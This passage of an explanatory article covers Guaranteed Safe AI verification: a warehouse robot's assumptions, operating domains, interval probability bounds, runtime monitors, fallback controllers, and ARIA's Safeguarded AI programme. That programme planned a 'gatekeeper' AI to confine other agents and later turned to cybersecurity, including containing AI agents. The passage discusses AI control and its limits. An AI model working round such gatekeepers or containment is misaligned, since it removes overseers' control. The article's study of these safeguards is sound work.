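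If somebody runs towards the robot at 5 metres per second, they cover 3.5 metres in those 0.7 seconds and may collide with it while it is still moving. No component guarantees that people walk slowly, so this remains a domain assumption in Zave and Jackson's sense, like the assumptions about the light, the floor and the clear view. The detector's guarantee is also hard to establish, because nobody can define a person in terms of pixels. Dalrymple and colleagues point to methods that start from the requirement on the whole system and infer what each component must guarantee.

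Contracts that depend on each other can also fail to guarantee the intended behavior of the whole system. Suppose two robots meet at a crossing, and each guarantees that it will eventually move if the other eventually moves. Both can stand still forever without breaking either contract. This circular reasoning is valid for safety properties if each component keeps its guarantee for one more step whenever the other has kept its own so far. For liveness properties, such as eventually moving, at least one robot must guarantee that it will move without relying on the other to move first.

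### A declared operating domain

If no component guarantees an assumption, it can go into a declared operating domain, which lists the conditions under which the system's guarantee applies. Makers of self-driving cars call this the "operational design domain". In Dalrymple and colleagues' driving example, the car meets its full specification in the declared scenarios, and a backup system maintains a smaller core of safety requirements outside them.

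A narrow domain makes the proof easier but the robot less useful. If the domain excludes wet floors, the robot has to park whenever the floor is wet. An availability of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, so one hour of wet floor would exceed that limit even if the robot never broke down. The operator may accept the downtime or pay for brakes that work on wet concrete.

### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

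The Markov chain for the robot's stalls and breakdowns contained exact numbers, which engineers would have had to estimate. An interval model replaces each number with a range and looks for the combination of values that gives the worst result. Suppose the maintenance records support these ranges:

| Quantity | Single estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a stall in a working minute | 0.0005 | 0.00045 to 0.00055 |
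| Probability that a stall becomes a breakdown | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.14 |
| Average repair time | 10 minutes | 8 to 12 minutes |

The highest risk of a breakdown per working minute is 0.00055 × 0.14 = 0.000077. At that risk, the probability of completing a 480-minute shift without a breakdown is about (1 − 0.000077)^480 ≈ 96.4%. With the most favourable values it is 98.5%. The robot therefore meets the 95% requirement for every combination of values in the ranges, even if the probabilities change from minute to minute within those ranges, for instance because the robot stalls more often in the heat.

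The result is different for the 99.9% availability requirement, because we cannot tell from the records whether the robot meets it. For each minute of work, the worst values in the ranges imply 0.00055 minutes of stalling and 0.000077 × 12 = 0.000924 minutes of repair. The long-run availability is then 1/1.001474, or about 99.85%. The best values give 99.93%. With the single estimates, availability had exceeded the requirement by one part in a million.

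These worst cases are only as reliable as the ranges. If each of the three ranges is a 95% confidence interval, the confidence that all three contain the true values may be as low as 85%. The ranges also don't account for events that the model leaves out, such as a burst pipe that disables the robot for a week.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound that allows for such gaps. If a policy provably meets its specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the policy meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Suppose engineers prove that the robot never strikes anyone in the model, and that the model is wrong in at most one minute in 100,000. The bound is 99.5% for one shift but only about 30% for 250 shifts. The real figure is probably much higher, since most departures from the model would not cause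 a collision. But to support this value of ε by testing at 95% confidence, the engineers would need about 300,000 minutes, or 625 shifts, without a departure from the model.

### Monitoring the assumptions

A monitor can check during operation whether the environment's behaviour still matches the model. In *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021) use a program to translate one description of the environment into both a model for verification and a monitor for the running system, so the two cannot differ unnoticed.

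One example is a car's cruise control, which receives four yes-or-no inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. These inputs have 16 possible combinations at each step. If engineers assume that nobody brakes and accelerates at once, 12 remain, so the verifier has fewer cases to check. But if the software crashes when a driver presses both pedals, the verifier will still accept it, because the model excludes that case. A runtime monitor can report when the assumption is violated. If this happens in a test, engineers can correct the model. If it happens on the road, a failsafe system has to take over.

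The proof establishes that the robot is safe *if* the assumptions hold, and the monitor checks the assumptions. Monitoring is therefore useful even when there is a guarantee, contrary to another claim by the critic who doubted sound models.

But a late warning may be useless. If a person is running at 5 metres per second, the robot needs 0.675 + 3.5 metres to stop in time, so the monitor must detect the runner at least 4.2 metres away. Changes in probabilities are even harder to detect quickly. If the chance of a stall rises from 0.00055 to 0.001 per minute, the robot stalls about once every two shifts instead of once every four, and it would take weeks to distinguish this from bad luck.

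The system also needs a safe way to respond. A car cannot simply switch off its controller on a motorway. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes one solution, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, more conservative one. The verifier checks that, a couple of steps ahead, the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety. If it could not, the simple controller takes over at once. This removes the need to prove that the advanced controller is always safe, and it shortens the period that each check must cover. The simple controller still needs its own proof, which rests on assumptions about brakes and floors.

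### How ARIA's programme changed

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began with much the same plan as the 2024 proposal, and Dalrymple was its first director. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper", built with advanced AI, that would let other AI agents act only within agreed limits, for example when balancing an electricity grid. ARIA (2025) set aside £18 million for one team to develop the machine learning for this.

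ARIA never made the award. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, November 2025), Dalrymple explains that leading AI models had improved faster than expected, so many of the necessary abilities would probably appear without ARIA's help. The £18 million went instead to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

By May 2026 the programme had also dropped its emphasis on the gatekeeper. Ammann, who now directs it, writes that an international consensus on using gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time. The programme had also hoped that the most dangerous models might not become openly available, but concluded that this hope had proved false. A gatekeeper offers little protection against people who can download a powerful model and run it without one.

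The new focus is cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects that range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. An earlier American programme provides encouraging evidence for this choice, since its formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, but the change also answers part of Dickson's criticism, because software interacts largely with other software, which engineers can describe much more exactly than they can describe people.

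In the longer term, Ammann wants one mathematical framework for systems that combine software, continuous physical motion, neural networks and several kinds of uncertainty, including probabilities known only as ranges. The specifications would include probabilistic temporal formulas and comparisons with doing nothing. She suggests that verification of scientific models of climate or epidemics may have to aim for consistency rather than correctness, which is a much weaker goal because a consistent model can still be wrong.

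Ammann writes that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Her programme therefore funds tools that help people audit both by looking for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. In the warehouse example, a proof checker could confirm the emergency stop calculation, but someone who knows the building would still have to say whether the staff ever run, and whether they can step out from behind a shelf less than three metres from the robot.
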